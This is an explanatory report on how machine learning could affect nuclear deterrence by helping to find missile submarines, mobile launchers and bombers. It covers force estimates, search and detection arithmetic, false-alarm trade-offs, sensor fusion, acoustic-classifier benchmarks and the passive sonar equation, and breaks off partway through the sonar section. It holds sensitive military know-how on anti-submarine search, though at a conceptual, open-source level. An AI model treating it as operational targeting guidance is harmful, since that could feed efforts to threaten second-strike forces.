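# AI and nuclear deterrence: finding hidden nuclear weapons and flying nuclear-capable aircraft

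## How nuclear weapons survive a first strike

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. Between two states with nuclear weapons, that loss would come from retaliation with the weapons that a first strike failed to destroy. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides can credibly retaliate and inflict unacceptable damage.

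A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. It depends on survivability, the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force outlasts an attack to retaliate, so a large arsenal does not guarantee it. A single submarine that nobody can find may add more to survivability than a hundred missiles parked in the open.

The threat to survivability is a counterforce strike, an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces rather than on its cities. A counterforce strike that destroyed every weapon at once would be a "splendid first strike", and the attacker would need to know the position of every submarine and mobile launcher. Lalwani named two other ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate: disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. Of the three, only a splendid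 first strike requires finding the weapons, which is why artificial intelligence that helps to find things has become a question for nuclear strategy. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that new technologies, including machine learning, could let a state track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers persistently. They add that the same technologies could help the weapons' owner deceive the searcher and protect its force. Analysts disagree about which effect will be stronger.

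### What protects each kind of weapon

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, by hiding and moving them, and by having so many that an attacker cannot destroy them all. Most forces rely on a mix of these methods.

A missile in a silo relies on hardening. It sits in an underground shaft of reinforced concrete with a heavy door, and a warhead has to land close to the silo to wreck it. Silo locations are known, however. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) follows construction at five individual silos at Tatishchevo, a Russian missile field, in satellite images from February 2026. More powerful warheads can also counter hardening, and the paper notes reports that one version of Russia's Yars missile carries them for use against hardened targets.

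Spreading warheads across many silos also helps them survive, because an attacker may have to use more warheads than it destroys. The United States has 400 silo-based missiles with one warhead each, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo, to allow for misses and duds, would use 800 warheads to destroy 400. That is close to half of the 1,796 or so strategic warheads that Russia has deployed. Putting several warheads on one missile reverses the advantage. Russia's 40 old SS-18 missiles could carry up to 400 warheads, so an attacker could in principle destroy ten warheads with one accurate shot.

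A country with missiles in silos can also fire them before the incoming warheads arrive. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades for this reason. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide sit on ballistic missiles at high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China seems to be moving toward the same posture. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. This assessment comes from a rival of China, and nobody outside government can check it.

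A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. It relies on an attacker not knowing where it is, rather than on concrete, for protection. Lalwani said launchers can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and do not stay anywhere for long. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none on its roads. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributed this to domestic politics, saying Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven past their homes.

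A mobile launcher is protected only while it is out of its garrison. In garrison it is a large vehicle in a known location, and Russian garrisons have not always kept up with new equipment. Kristensen and colleagues saw support vehicles in the open under camouflage nets and whole brigades on temporary concrete tarmacs. Russia has also stationed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions, officially to cover their movements. Kristensen and colleagues think this may indicate that the laser is meant to blind spy satellites.

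Aircraft are the easiest of these targets to destroy. A nuclear-capable aircraft, meaning one equipped and certified to deliver nuclear weapons, sits on an airfield that every adversary has mapped, and a nearby explosion can destroy it. To protect its aircraft, an air force can spread them over more airfields in a crisis or get them into the air when warning of an attack comes. Both take time. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and the United States keeps about 300 nuclear weapons in storage at its bomber bases, so ground crews would have to load the bombers before they could be used to retaliate.

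Bombers need to be dispersed so that an attacker has to strike more places, but dispersal does not by itself hide them. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, and the fleet fell from around 67 aircraft to about 60. That same year, Russia spread significant numbers of its bombers over three other airbases, Belaya, Dyagilevo and Olenya. Kristensen and Korda know this because the aircraft were visible in commercial satellite images.

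### Missile submarines in the open ocean and in bastions

A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. Once submerged, it depends on concealment more than any other weapon discussed here. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers mostly have to listen for submarines. Builders make them harder to hear by isolating machinery from the hull and quietening the propeller. Nuclear-powered submarines are quiet enough that they have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

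Submarines are vulnerable in port. Stefanick, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, assumes that satellites can detect any submarine at its pier, in a repair yard or on the surface on its way to sea. Part of the fleet would therefore be exposed to a surprise strike, and retaliation would depend on the submarines already on patrol. Britain has four missile submarines and always keeps at least one at sea, carrying about 40 warheads.

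A single submarine that survives a first strike could destroy dozens of cities, even at the lower of two estimates of how many warheads it carries. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a submarine could carry as many as 200, which looks high for normal service. Kristensen and Korda's force estimates imply that each American submarine carries 20 missiles with four or five warheads apiece, or 80 to 100 warheads in all.

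The three largest nuclear powers protect their submarines in different ways. American submarines have direct access to the Atlantic and Pacific, where they operate largely without escort. They rely on the size of the area, tens of millions of square kilometres, to make searching for them impractical. According to Stefanick, this means the US Navy does not have to commit other ships to guarding them.

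Russia and China cannot count on their submarines staying hidden. American attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, can detect them more easily, and Russian and Chinese ports lie close to the territory of US allies, who can watch submarines leave. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Winter-Levy noted, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean.

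Later in the Cold War, the Soviet Union protected its missile submarines by keeping them in bastions, which are defended sea areas near home. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the north, and the Sea of Okhotsk and waters near Kamchatka in the Pacific. Analysts believe that China's missile submarines operate in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and perhaps in parts of the East China Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf. Land-based air defences cover these waters, and a state can also use attack submarines, surface ships, aircraft, mines and fixed seabed sensors against intruders. A bastion works only if the missiles can reach their targets from close to home. China's newest submarine missile, the JL-3, can fly more than 10,000 kilometres.

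A bastion gives the hunter less sea to search, but the hunter is much more likely to be sunk while searching it. The defender's ships are unavailable for other work while they guard the bastion. The hunter must also choose between sending submarines into the bastion and using them elsewhere. In 1986 the United States openly said that its attack submarines would go into Soviet bastions in a war. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, against 50 in service at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, and in a long conventional war it would need those 50 in many places at once.

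An American missile submarine relies on staying hidden, so it loses most of its protection if an enemy can find and follow it. A Russian or Chinese submarine that is found still has a defended sea around it. But these submarines are louder and the area to search is smaller, so a given improvement in sensors may find them sooner.

### How many weapons there are to find

The table gives the estimates of Kristensen and Korda for January 2026.

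| State | Missile submarines | Land-based missile launchers | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 400, all in silos | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| Russia | 13 | 324, in silos and on mobile launchers | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| China | 6 | 132 mobile intercontinental; 343 in silos; 300 mobile intermediate-range, about 100 of them with a nuclear role | 20 bombers |
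| France | 4 | none | about 50 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | none | none |
| India | 3 | 88 | 48 |
| Pakistan | none | 126 | 36 |

The nuclear forces of North Korea and Israel are harder to count. North Korea seems to have no operational submarine-launched missile, and most of its launcher numbers are unknown. Israel has five diesel-electric submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles, about 50 ballistic missile launchers, and about 50 aircraft that might have a nuclear role.

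The seven states in the table have 44 missile submarines in total, and several are always in refit. Mobile launchers are more numerous, but the Russian total is uncertain. Kristensen and Korda list 272 Topol-M and Yars missiles, which Russia bases both in silos and on vehicles, but do not say how many are on vehicles. The only firm figure is from 2012, when Russia finished deploying the Topol-M with 18 of its 78 missiles on vehicles. For India and Pakistan, Kristensen and Korda do not separate fixed launchers from mobile ones.

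Counting launchers also overstates what some states could fire at short notice. China stores most of its roughly 620 warheads away from its missiles, and Pakistan does the same. China has 320 silos for the DF-31B missile, while the US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. An attacker that could not tell which silos were full would have to target all of them.

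All these figures are estimates from open sources. The table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (2026) accompanies an estimate of about 28 launchers for the DF-41, China's newest established mobile missile, based on a count of garages at the bases. Russia last published treaty data on its strategic forces in September 2022, and New START, which required the data, expired in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda also lead the team that produces the Bulletin's figures, so agreement between the two sets of numbers is not independent confirmation.

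### What machine learning adds

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that matters most for this search. Engineers start with labelled examples, such as several thousand radar images, each marked "launcher" or "no launcher". They feed these to a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training changes the values in small steps to bring the model's outputs closer to the labels. The engineers then give the model a new image, and it returns a score for how strongly the image resembles the examples marked "launcher". Someone still has to decide how high a score justifies a closer look or the use of a weapon. The most successful machine learning models are deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. Fetter and Sankaran credit their rise to graphics processors that can handle large streams of data in parallel.

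A model of this kind can sort through far more data than human analysts could and find patterns too faint or complex for them to see, but it can only analyze what the sensors collected. If a recording didn't capture a submarine's sound, no later calculation can recover it. Nor can a model find a truck in a satellite image if the truck was inside a tunnel when the satellite passed. Fetter and Sankaran describe a commercial constellation of 21 imaging satellites that can photograph a given spot six times a day on average. That leaves about four hours between pictures, and a model can only infer what happened during that time.

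Armed forces can use artificial intelligence in three ways that bear on nuclear deterrence: to detect an enemy's weapons, to guide or fly aircraft, and to advise the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The third use raises separate questions about human judgement and the control of launch orders. Kristensen and Korda report that specialists assume artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems has so far done mainly support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, though secrecy makes this hard to verify. The rest of this report covers only detection and aircraft.

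## What it takes to find a hidden weapon

Finding a nuclear weapon involves four tasks, and a searcher can succeed at one and fail at the next. The searcher has to detect that something is there, classify what it is, locate it precisely enough to aim at it, and track it by continuously updating its position. A splendid first strike adds a fifth task, doing all of this for every weapon at once. Armed forces divide the work similarly. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* gives the US Air Force's sequence as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

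An attack submarine hunting with passive sonar, which only listens, has to complete several steps to find and follow even one missile submarine. When its crew detects a faint, steady hum, they have to compare it with earlier recordings to decide whether it comes from a missile submarine, an attack submarine or a freighter. Even if they classify it correctly, they cannot aim yet, because passive sonar gives the direction of a sound and at best a rough distance. To locate the target, they have to manoeuvre and take more bearings from other positions. They then have to follow it as it moves, without giving themselves away. Stefanick argues that a submarine cannot do this reliably for long on bearings alone unless it can move faster than its target while staying quiet. The target can also lead its follower over sensors that the target's side has laid on the seabed.

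Stefanick estimates how long it might take to find several missile submarines. In his scenario, ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea, roughly the area he assigns to Russia's bastions and, separately, to China's. His assumptions favour the hunters, who know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and are not hunted themselves. If the missile submarines stayed still, two hunters sweeping each fifth in parallel lanes would cover it in 63 days.

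A moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having detected it by time *t* is about 1 − e^(−t/T), where *T* is the 63 days of the exhaustive search. That chance never reaches 100%, and it takes about three times as long as the exhaustive search to reach 95% and more than four times as long to reach 99%. After 180 days the hunters have a 95% chance of having found any one submarine, but only a 77% chance of having found all five (0.95^5). After 60 days the chance of having found all five is about 10%. These figures overstate the chance of knowing where all five are at once, because they count a submarine as found if it was detected at any point. To know that, the hunters would have to keep following each submarine they found while they searched for the others.

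A navy can avoid the search by following each submarine from the moment it leaves port. Stefanick cites Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who told interviewers that the US Navy could count the Soviet missile submarines in port and had an attack submarine following each one at sea. If his recollection is right, the United States came close to completing all five tasks during the Cold War, without machine learning. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its Cold War advantage in quietness over Russia or China. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

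### Detection and false alarms

A detector's operators choose the score above which it reports a target. Lowering this threshold reduces missed detections, where a real target scores too low, but increases false alarms, where an empty patch of sea scores too high.

Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The vertical axis shows the detection probability, the share of real targets that the detector reports. The horizontal axis shows the false-alarm rate, the share of empty places or harmless objects that it wrongly reports. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. A detector that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, and a good one produces a curve that bows towards the top left corner, which represents detecting every target with no false alarms. Operators can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but they need a clearer signal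 or better processing to get a better curve. Machine learning may provide the better processing.

How useful a detector is at a given point on the curve depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose a navy divides 3 million square kilometres of ocean into 100,000 cells of 30 square kilometres each, and 10 of the cells contain a submarine. A detector with a 90% detection probability and a 1% false-alarm rate will, on average, flag 9 of those 10 cells. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 empty cells, so fewer than one in a hundred of its reports will be correct.

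For half of the reports to be true, the 9 correct ones would have to come with only 9 false ones. That would require cutting the false-alarm rate roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.009%. The table shows what happens if the navy raises the threshold to reach that rate. It assumes that the scores of empty cells and of occupied cells follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a 1% false-alarm rate goes with 90% detection.

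| False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Submarines reported, of 10 | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 9.9 | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7.0 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 4.6 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 26% | 2.6 | 1 | 72% |

When the detector is set strictly enough that most of its reports are true, it misses about three in four submarines. That may be good enough for a navy that wants to sink a few submarines in a long war, but it is useless for a splendid first strike, which must destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched.

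A better detector could avoid this problem. In the same idealised model, moving the two bell curves about 40% further apart would cut false alarms a hundredfold, so that half the reports were true, while keeping 90% detection. But this assumes that high scores from empty cells are as rare as they would be under a bell curve, and the real sea contains freighters, fishing boats and other things that can score high repeatedly.

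The same problem affects searches on land. Fetter and Sankaran note that an algorithm that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for mobile launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every true one. Their figures imply about a million other vehicles for each launcher, so the number of false targets depends heavily on how much of the country the attacker has to search. An attacker that could rule out cities and motorways would face far fewer false targets with the same algorithm.

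False alarms also do less harm when the searcher can dismiss them quickly. Stefanick's rule of thumb is to multiply the number of false alarms per hour by the hours needed to check each one. If the result is far below one, false alarms barely slow the search. A submarine that meets one false alarm every ten hours and dismisses it in half an hour loses little time. If it meets one for every hour of searching and needs an hour to check it, it loses half its time. Stefanick adds that sweeping a large area with a sensor requires thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a signal is real, so the 1,000 false reports in the example could recur with every pass.

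### How a lost contact spreads

A correct report also goes out of date. If a searcher locates a submarine and then loses it, the submarine may be anywhere inside a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since then. At 5 knots (9.3 kilometres per hour), it can travel 222 kilometres in 24 hours. The circle then covers about 155,000 square kilometres, somewhat more than England. The area grows with the square of the time, so after 48 hours it is four times as large.

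A searcher that arrives late may never find the submarine. *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, by Washburn and Hohzaki, describes a simple model in which the searcher spreads its effort evenly over the growing circle the submarine could be in. If the searcher can cover an area ρ per hour and the submarine's top speed is *S*, the rate of detection at time *t* is ρ/(πS²t²). Added up over an endless search that starts at time τ, this gives ρ/(πS²τ) expected detections. Because that number is finite, the chance of finding the submarine stays below a limit that is less than 1, however long the search lasts.

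Stefanick's attack submarines each sweep 200 square kilometres per hour. In this model, one that starts searching an hour after a 5-knot submarine disappears has at most a 52% chance of finding it again. The chance falls to at most 12% if the search starts after six hours and 3% if it starts after a day. An aircraft that searched ten times as fast would have a 27% chance if it started after a day.

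Software could help considerably by shortening the delay. If analysts need six hours to notice a submarine in a recording and a model needs one, the ceiling rises from 12% to 52% with the same sensor and ship. Joe Buff, a novelist who writes about submarine warfare for *The Submarine Review*, lists processing time among the limits that any detection system would face, even one based on undiscovered physics. He also points out that searching the area might take longer than the searcher's commanders have to decide.

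### Combining looks and sensors

The most direct way to cut false alarms is to search again. If the navy in the example searches its 100,000 cells twice, it can count only the cells that the detector reports both times. As long as errors in the two searches are independent, the detector reports a cell containing a submarine both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and an empty cell both times with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The navy would then find about 8 submarines and get about 10 false reports. If it searched a third time and required a report in all three searches, it would find about 7 submarines and get an average of 0.1 false reports. If it instead required reports in at least two of the three searches, it would find 97% of the submarines and get about 30 false reports.

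Three looks with an ordinary detector can therefore match one look with an extraordinary detector. This holds only if the submarine stays in its cell between looks, or if the searcher can predict which cell it has moved to. For a submarine moving at 5 knots, the first condition requires looks within a few minutes of each other.

Looks with different kinds of sensor work the same way. Data fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, and American early warning of missile attack already depends on it. Fetter and Sankaran explain that US doctrine allows the launch of silo-based missiles under attack only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. The satellites detect the heat of the launch, and the radars detect the warheads in flight. This requirement, which they call "dual phenomenology", makes it much less likely that a single fault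 or natural event will cause a false alarm in both systems.

A second look does not remove errors that it shares with the first. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 false reports come from something that stays put and sets off the detector every time, such as a wreck or a noisy stretch of coast. A second look removes nearly all of the other 900, but the 100 remain. The navy is left with 8 correct reports and about 108 false ones, so only 7% of its reports are true, compared with 45% if the errors were independent. A third look with the same detector barely helps. Missed detections can persist too, as when ten satellite photographs of a tunnel entrance all miss the launcher inside.

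Running a second model on the same data may be less useful than it seems. Fetter and Sankaran review experiments in which researchers made a neural network misclassify images by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. Networks that other people had built separately, and even other types of algorithm, often misclassified the same images. The experiments show that separately built models can share a weakness, but not how often their ordinary mistakes coincide, because the researchers were trying to cause errors. A sensor that relies on different physics is a safer check than a second model run on the same image.

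Fusion becomes harder when the targets move, because the software has to decide which reports come from the same target. Suppose sensors cover the navy's 3 million square kilometres every six hours, with 1,000 false reports each time. In six hours a 5-knot submarine can reach any point in a circle of 9,700 square kilometres, which contains on average just over three false reports from the next pass. The software could link the original contact to any of them. Three passes after the original contact, there are more than 30 possible tracks, most of them false. With 10 false reports per pass, the circle would nearly always contain none, and false tracks would soon die out. The software could also remove many false links by assuming that submarines hold a steady course, but a captain could then escape more easily by changing course.

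Stefanick reports that, in theory, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power when false alarms exceed a certain density, which differs from system to system. Tracking can improve if the software combines the raw data from all the sensors before deciding whether anything is there, because a signal too faint to trigger any single sensor may still show up along a plausible path. This produces fewer false tracks, but the sensors have to send far more data, and an enemy can jam or cut the links that carry it.

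### Why test scores say little about a search

Most published results for machine learning come from a test set, which is made up of labelled examples that engineers hold back from training. Test sets usually contain about equal numbers of each class. In a test with as many submarines as empty cells, the detector with 90% detection and 1% false alarms would look very good, because 99% of its submarine reports would be true. In the ocean example, only 0.9% are true. Overall accuracy is also misleading when targets are rare, because a program that reported "no submarine" in every cell would be right 99.99% of the time.

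A test can also be too easy because its examples closely resemble the training data. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *UniqueShip* with underwater recordings of merchant ships in Canadian waters. Researchers often cut long recordings into short clips and randomly assign them to training and test sets, so clips of the same ship end up in both. A model can then score well by memorising individual ships. On one widely used collection with five classes, a model scored 89% with a random split but only 42% when no ship appeared in both sets. Guessing would give about 20%. The gap was smaller on two other collections, at about 10 to 12 percentage points on one and 8 to 21 on the other.

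Other work suggests that the problem is common. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) reports that almost no earlier studies in the field had disclosed how they divided their data. Some researchers have adopted stricter tests. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) describes training a model on recordings made up to November 2017 and testing it on later ones, which is closer to how a navy would use it. Almost 60% of the test samples came from ships that were absent from the training data.

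Memorising individual ships can be useful. A navy hunting Russia's 13 missile submarines would want to recognise each one, and Hashemi and colleagues found that individual vessels do have distinctive sounds. But the navy would need good recordings of every submarine, and those recordings would have to still match the submarine after repairs and at different speeds. For a new submarine, it would have to rely on what the model had learned from others. In the UniqueShip experiments, doubling the number of ships in the training data raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, against about 1 point for doubling the hours of audio. But there are far fewer missile submarines than freighters to record, so a navy would soon run out of new ones. The contents of navies' classified archives are unknown.

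Public test sets also leave out much of what makes a search difficult. UniqueShip includes clips with a single ship within 2 kilometres of the microphone, and clips of background noise with no ship within 8 kilometres. It has no clips with two ships close by or with the only ship 5 kilometres away. Its standard test also couldn't confirm a false-alarm rate as low as the 0.009% that the navy in the example needs. One test split of the balanced version has roughly 3,100 background clips. If a model raised no false alarms in any of them, its true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, by the usual statistical rule.

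Conditions can also change after training. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Patrick Tucker, Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile seen from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, said that the program had been 90% confident in its answers. Both figures come only from his remarks, and the program is now five years old, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are.

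The misplaced confidence matters most when the Air Force or anyone else combines reports, because fusion software gives more weight to reports with higher stated confidence. If the software accepted the stated confidence of two such reports, treated them as independent and started from even odds, it would calculate odds of 81 to 1 that a missile was there. If the correct confidence for each report were only 25%, the correct odds would be 9 to 1 against.

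## Machine learning in sonar

Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres through seawater, and sometimes thousands. Electromagnetic waves, such as light and radar, travel between a few centimetres and 100 metres, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, an article about submarine hunting in warming seas.

### What a submarine sounds like

A nuclear submarine always makes some noise. Pumps move coolant around the reactor, steam drives turbines, and in most designs gears slow the turbines' rotation to the speed of the propeller. Each machine vibrates at frequencies that depend on how fast it turns, and the vibration passes through its mountings and the hull into the water. On a recording it appears as steady tones, which sonar operators call narrowband tonals. The propeller and the water flowing over the hull add a hiss across many frequencies. At higher speeds, low pressure around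 the propeller blades also creates bubbles that collapse noisily, a process called cavitation.

China's attack submarines show how much the mountings affect noise. In 2018 Japan's navy easily picked up the tonals of a Type 093A near the Senkaku Islands, although the submarine was probably moving slowly. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, infer in RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025) that its hull was too small for the floating platform that isolates machinery in most Western and Russian submarines. They think that a later version probably has an airbag platform, and that China's next attack submarine will have an electric drive that needs no reduction gears. Much of this comes from academic papers, an interview and slides that a Chinese admiral leaked, which are better evidence of the submarines' designs than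 of their measured noise.

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. Warmth, salt and pressure speed it up, and it bends towards water where it travels more slowly. In much of the deep ocean, the water at first gets colder with depth, so sound from near the surface bends downwards. Further down, the temperature levels off while the pressure keeps rising, so the sound bends back up. It may return to the surface 50 or 60 kilometres away, after passing beneath most of the water in between.

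Wind often mixes the top layer of the sea to an even temperature. Sound that starts in this layer tends to stay there, so little of it reaches the water just below, called a shadow zone. Sonar on a ship's hull can miss a submarine in this zone even at close range. A submarine may therefore be easy to hear on one day and inaudible at the same distance on another.

A hydrophone is an underwater microphone that turns changes in pressure into a voltage. One hydrophone picks up sound from all around it, but an array can favour a single direction. A computer delays each hydrophone's signal so that sound from that direction lines up, then adds the signals. This strengthens sound from a target in that direction, while noise from elsewhere partly cancels out. Submarines carry arrays on their hulls and tow longer ones behind them, and the United States began laying hydrophones on the ocean floor in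 the 1950s. A sonobuoy is a small disposable sensor that an aircraft drops into the sea. Its float holds a radio, and its hydrophone hangs below on a cable. A sonobuoy has too few hydrophones to gain much from adding signals, so it has to be fairly close to a submarine to detect it.

### The passive sonar equation

The passive sonar equation brings these factors together. Its terms are in decibels (dB), which express ratios: 3 dB doubles the power of a sound and 10 dB multiplies it by ten. The equation is

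SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

The values in the table are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy. They do not describe a real submarine.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | How loud the submarine would be 1 metre away | 110 dB |
| TL, transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor | 60 dB at 1 km |
| NL, noise level | How loud the sea is at the same frequencies, because of wind, waves, shipping and animals | 70 dB |
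| AG, array gain | How much the array strengthens the signal relative to the noise | 20 dB |
| DT, detection threshold | The signal-to-noise ratio that the detector needs for a chosen detection probability and false-alarm rate | 0 dB |
| SE, signal excess | What remains | 0 dB |

The signal excess in the example is zero at 1 kilometre, so the detector only just achieves its chosen performance. If the submarine moves further away, the operators must accept more missed detections or more false alarms.

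Submarine builders try to lower the source level. Searchers can raise the array gain with a longer array or lower the detection threshold with better processing. Machine learning mainly lowers the threshold. Neither side has much control over the noise of the sea or how sound travels through it.

Real source levels are secret, and public estimates disagree. Stefanick cites a Chinese source from the early 2000s that put China's Type 094 missile submarine at 120 decibels, about equal to the American Los Angeles class of attack submarine. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence assessed the Type 094 as more detectable than Russia's Akula class, which was roughly as detectable as the Los Angeles class. The 120-decibel figure is also hard to interpret unless we know which frequencies the measurement covered.

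### What a few decibels are worth

If sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), its transmission loss over *r* metres is 20 log₁₀(r) dB, so the loss in the example is 60 dB at 1,000 metres. Improving the detection threshold by 3 dB lets the detector tolerate a loss of 63 dB, which extends its range to about 1,400 metres. Improving it by 6 dB doubles the range to 2,000 metres.

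Sound that stays between the surface and the seabed, or inside a layer of water, spreads mainly sideways. In the ideal case, called cylindrical spreading, the loss is 10 log₁₀(r), so each extra decibel adds more range than it would under spherical spreading. Engineers often use 15 log₁₀(r) for conditions between the two.

| Spreading | Range after a 3 dB gain | Range after a 6 dB gain |
|---|---|---|
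| Spherical | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Intermediate | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Cylindrical | 2 times | 4 times |

In the real sea, a 6 dB gain does not always double a detector's range. Seawater absorbs high-pitched sound, by about 1 dB per kilometre at 10,000 cycles per second, so a detector with a range of 5.4 kilometres at that frequency would reach only 8 kilometres with the extra 6 dB. Absorption hardly affects the low tones of a submarine's machinery over such distances, and the bending of sound matters more for them. Six extra decibels may add nothing if the submarine is in a shadow zone, or they may suddenly make it audible tens of kilometres away, where the sound returns to the surface.

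Small gains in range can greatly affect a search. In Stefanick's search scenario, the hunters had about a 10% chance of finding all five missile submarines within 60 days. Under spherical spreading, a 3 dB gain would raise that to about 22%, and a 6 dB gain to about 45%. But if the missile submarines became 6 dB quieter, the chance would fall back to 10%.

The hunters could instead keep the same range and use the gain to reduce false alarms. In the previous section's idealised detector, cutting false alarms a hundredfold meant moving the two bell curves about 40% further apart. That takes roughly 1.5 dB of gain for a detector that measures only the energy that arrives, and roughly 3 dB for one designed around a known signal shape.

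Under ideal conditions, a sonar could also gain 3 dB by using twice as many hydrophones, or by listening four times as long with a detector that measures energy. Stefanick points out that both methods have limits. A longer array needs a longer vessel or, if a submarine tows it, more careful manoeuvring, and there may not be time to listen longer in a fast-moving situation. The sea also distorts sound differently from place to place and moment to moment, so signals from widely spaced hydrophones or long recordings no longer line up well.

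If engineers know exactly how the signal and the noise behave, statistical theory gives them a detector that no other algorithm, including a neural network, can outperform. It compares how probable the recording would be with a submarine and without one. Machine learning can help when that knowledge is missing, for example when nobody knows which tones a submarine makes or when the noise keeps changing. It can also catch a faint line on a screen that a tired operator would miss.

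### From recorded sound to a scored contact

A learned classifier begins with a long list of pressure measurements. Two studies from 2026 show how these are typically prepared. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* takes recordings from ShipsEar, a public Spanish collection, reduces them from 52,734 measurements per second to a third of that rate, and cuts them into 5-second clips. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* describes 5-second clips at 16,000 measurements per second, so each clip is a list of 80,000 numbers.

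Software usually turns a clip into a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It divides the clip into short windows and calculates how much energy each window contains at each frequency. A pump running at constant speed appears as a straight line, and the line drifts if the pump speeds up. One-second windows can separate tones about one cycle per second apart. Shorter windows show brief sounds more clearly but blur neighbouring tones together.

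The software can also measure how the propeller's hiss rises and falls. If a propeller has seven blades and turns once a second, the hiss may pulse seven times a second. The pulse rate provides information about the propeller's blade count and speed even when the individual tones are too faint to detect.

The spectrogram then goes into a neural network. Early layers respond to small patterns, such as a short piece of a line. Later layers combine these into larger ones, such as a set of evenly spaced lines from one machine. The final layer gives a score for each class in the training data. Engineers can start with a network already trained on other data. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* tests this with a large model trained on speech, which is far easier to collect than labelled ship noise.

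Finally, other software compares the scores with a threshold, combines the results of successive clips and adds a bearing from the array if there is one. An operator then sees a contact and decides whether to pursue it. A classifier that scored 5-second clips from eight sonobuoys would make 5,760 decisions an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 58 false alerts an hour. Requiring several high scores in a row would remove many of them, but not those caused by a passing freighter.

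Another weakness of many classifiers is that they must assign every sound to a class from their training data. If that data contained only cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs, the model would divide its score among those four even when the sound came from a submarine. Open-set methods let a model reject all of its known classes. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) applies these methods to recognising individual vessels and tests them across separate passages of a ship. This is close to what a navy would need to recognise individual submarines.

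### What the public experiments measure

Nearly all the public data come from surface ships, partly because of how researchers label the recordings. Ocean Networks Canada records underwater sound and collects the radio signals ships send to report their identity and position. Researchers match the signals to the recordings to work out which ship made each sound. A submerged submarine does not broadcast its position, so this method cannot label recordings of one.

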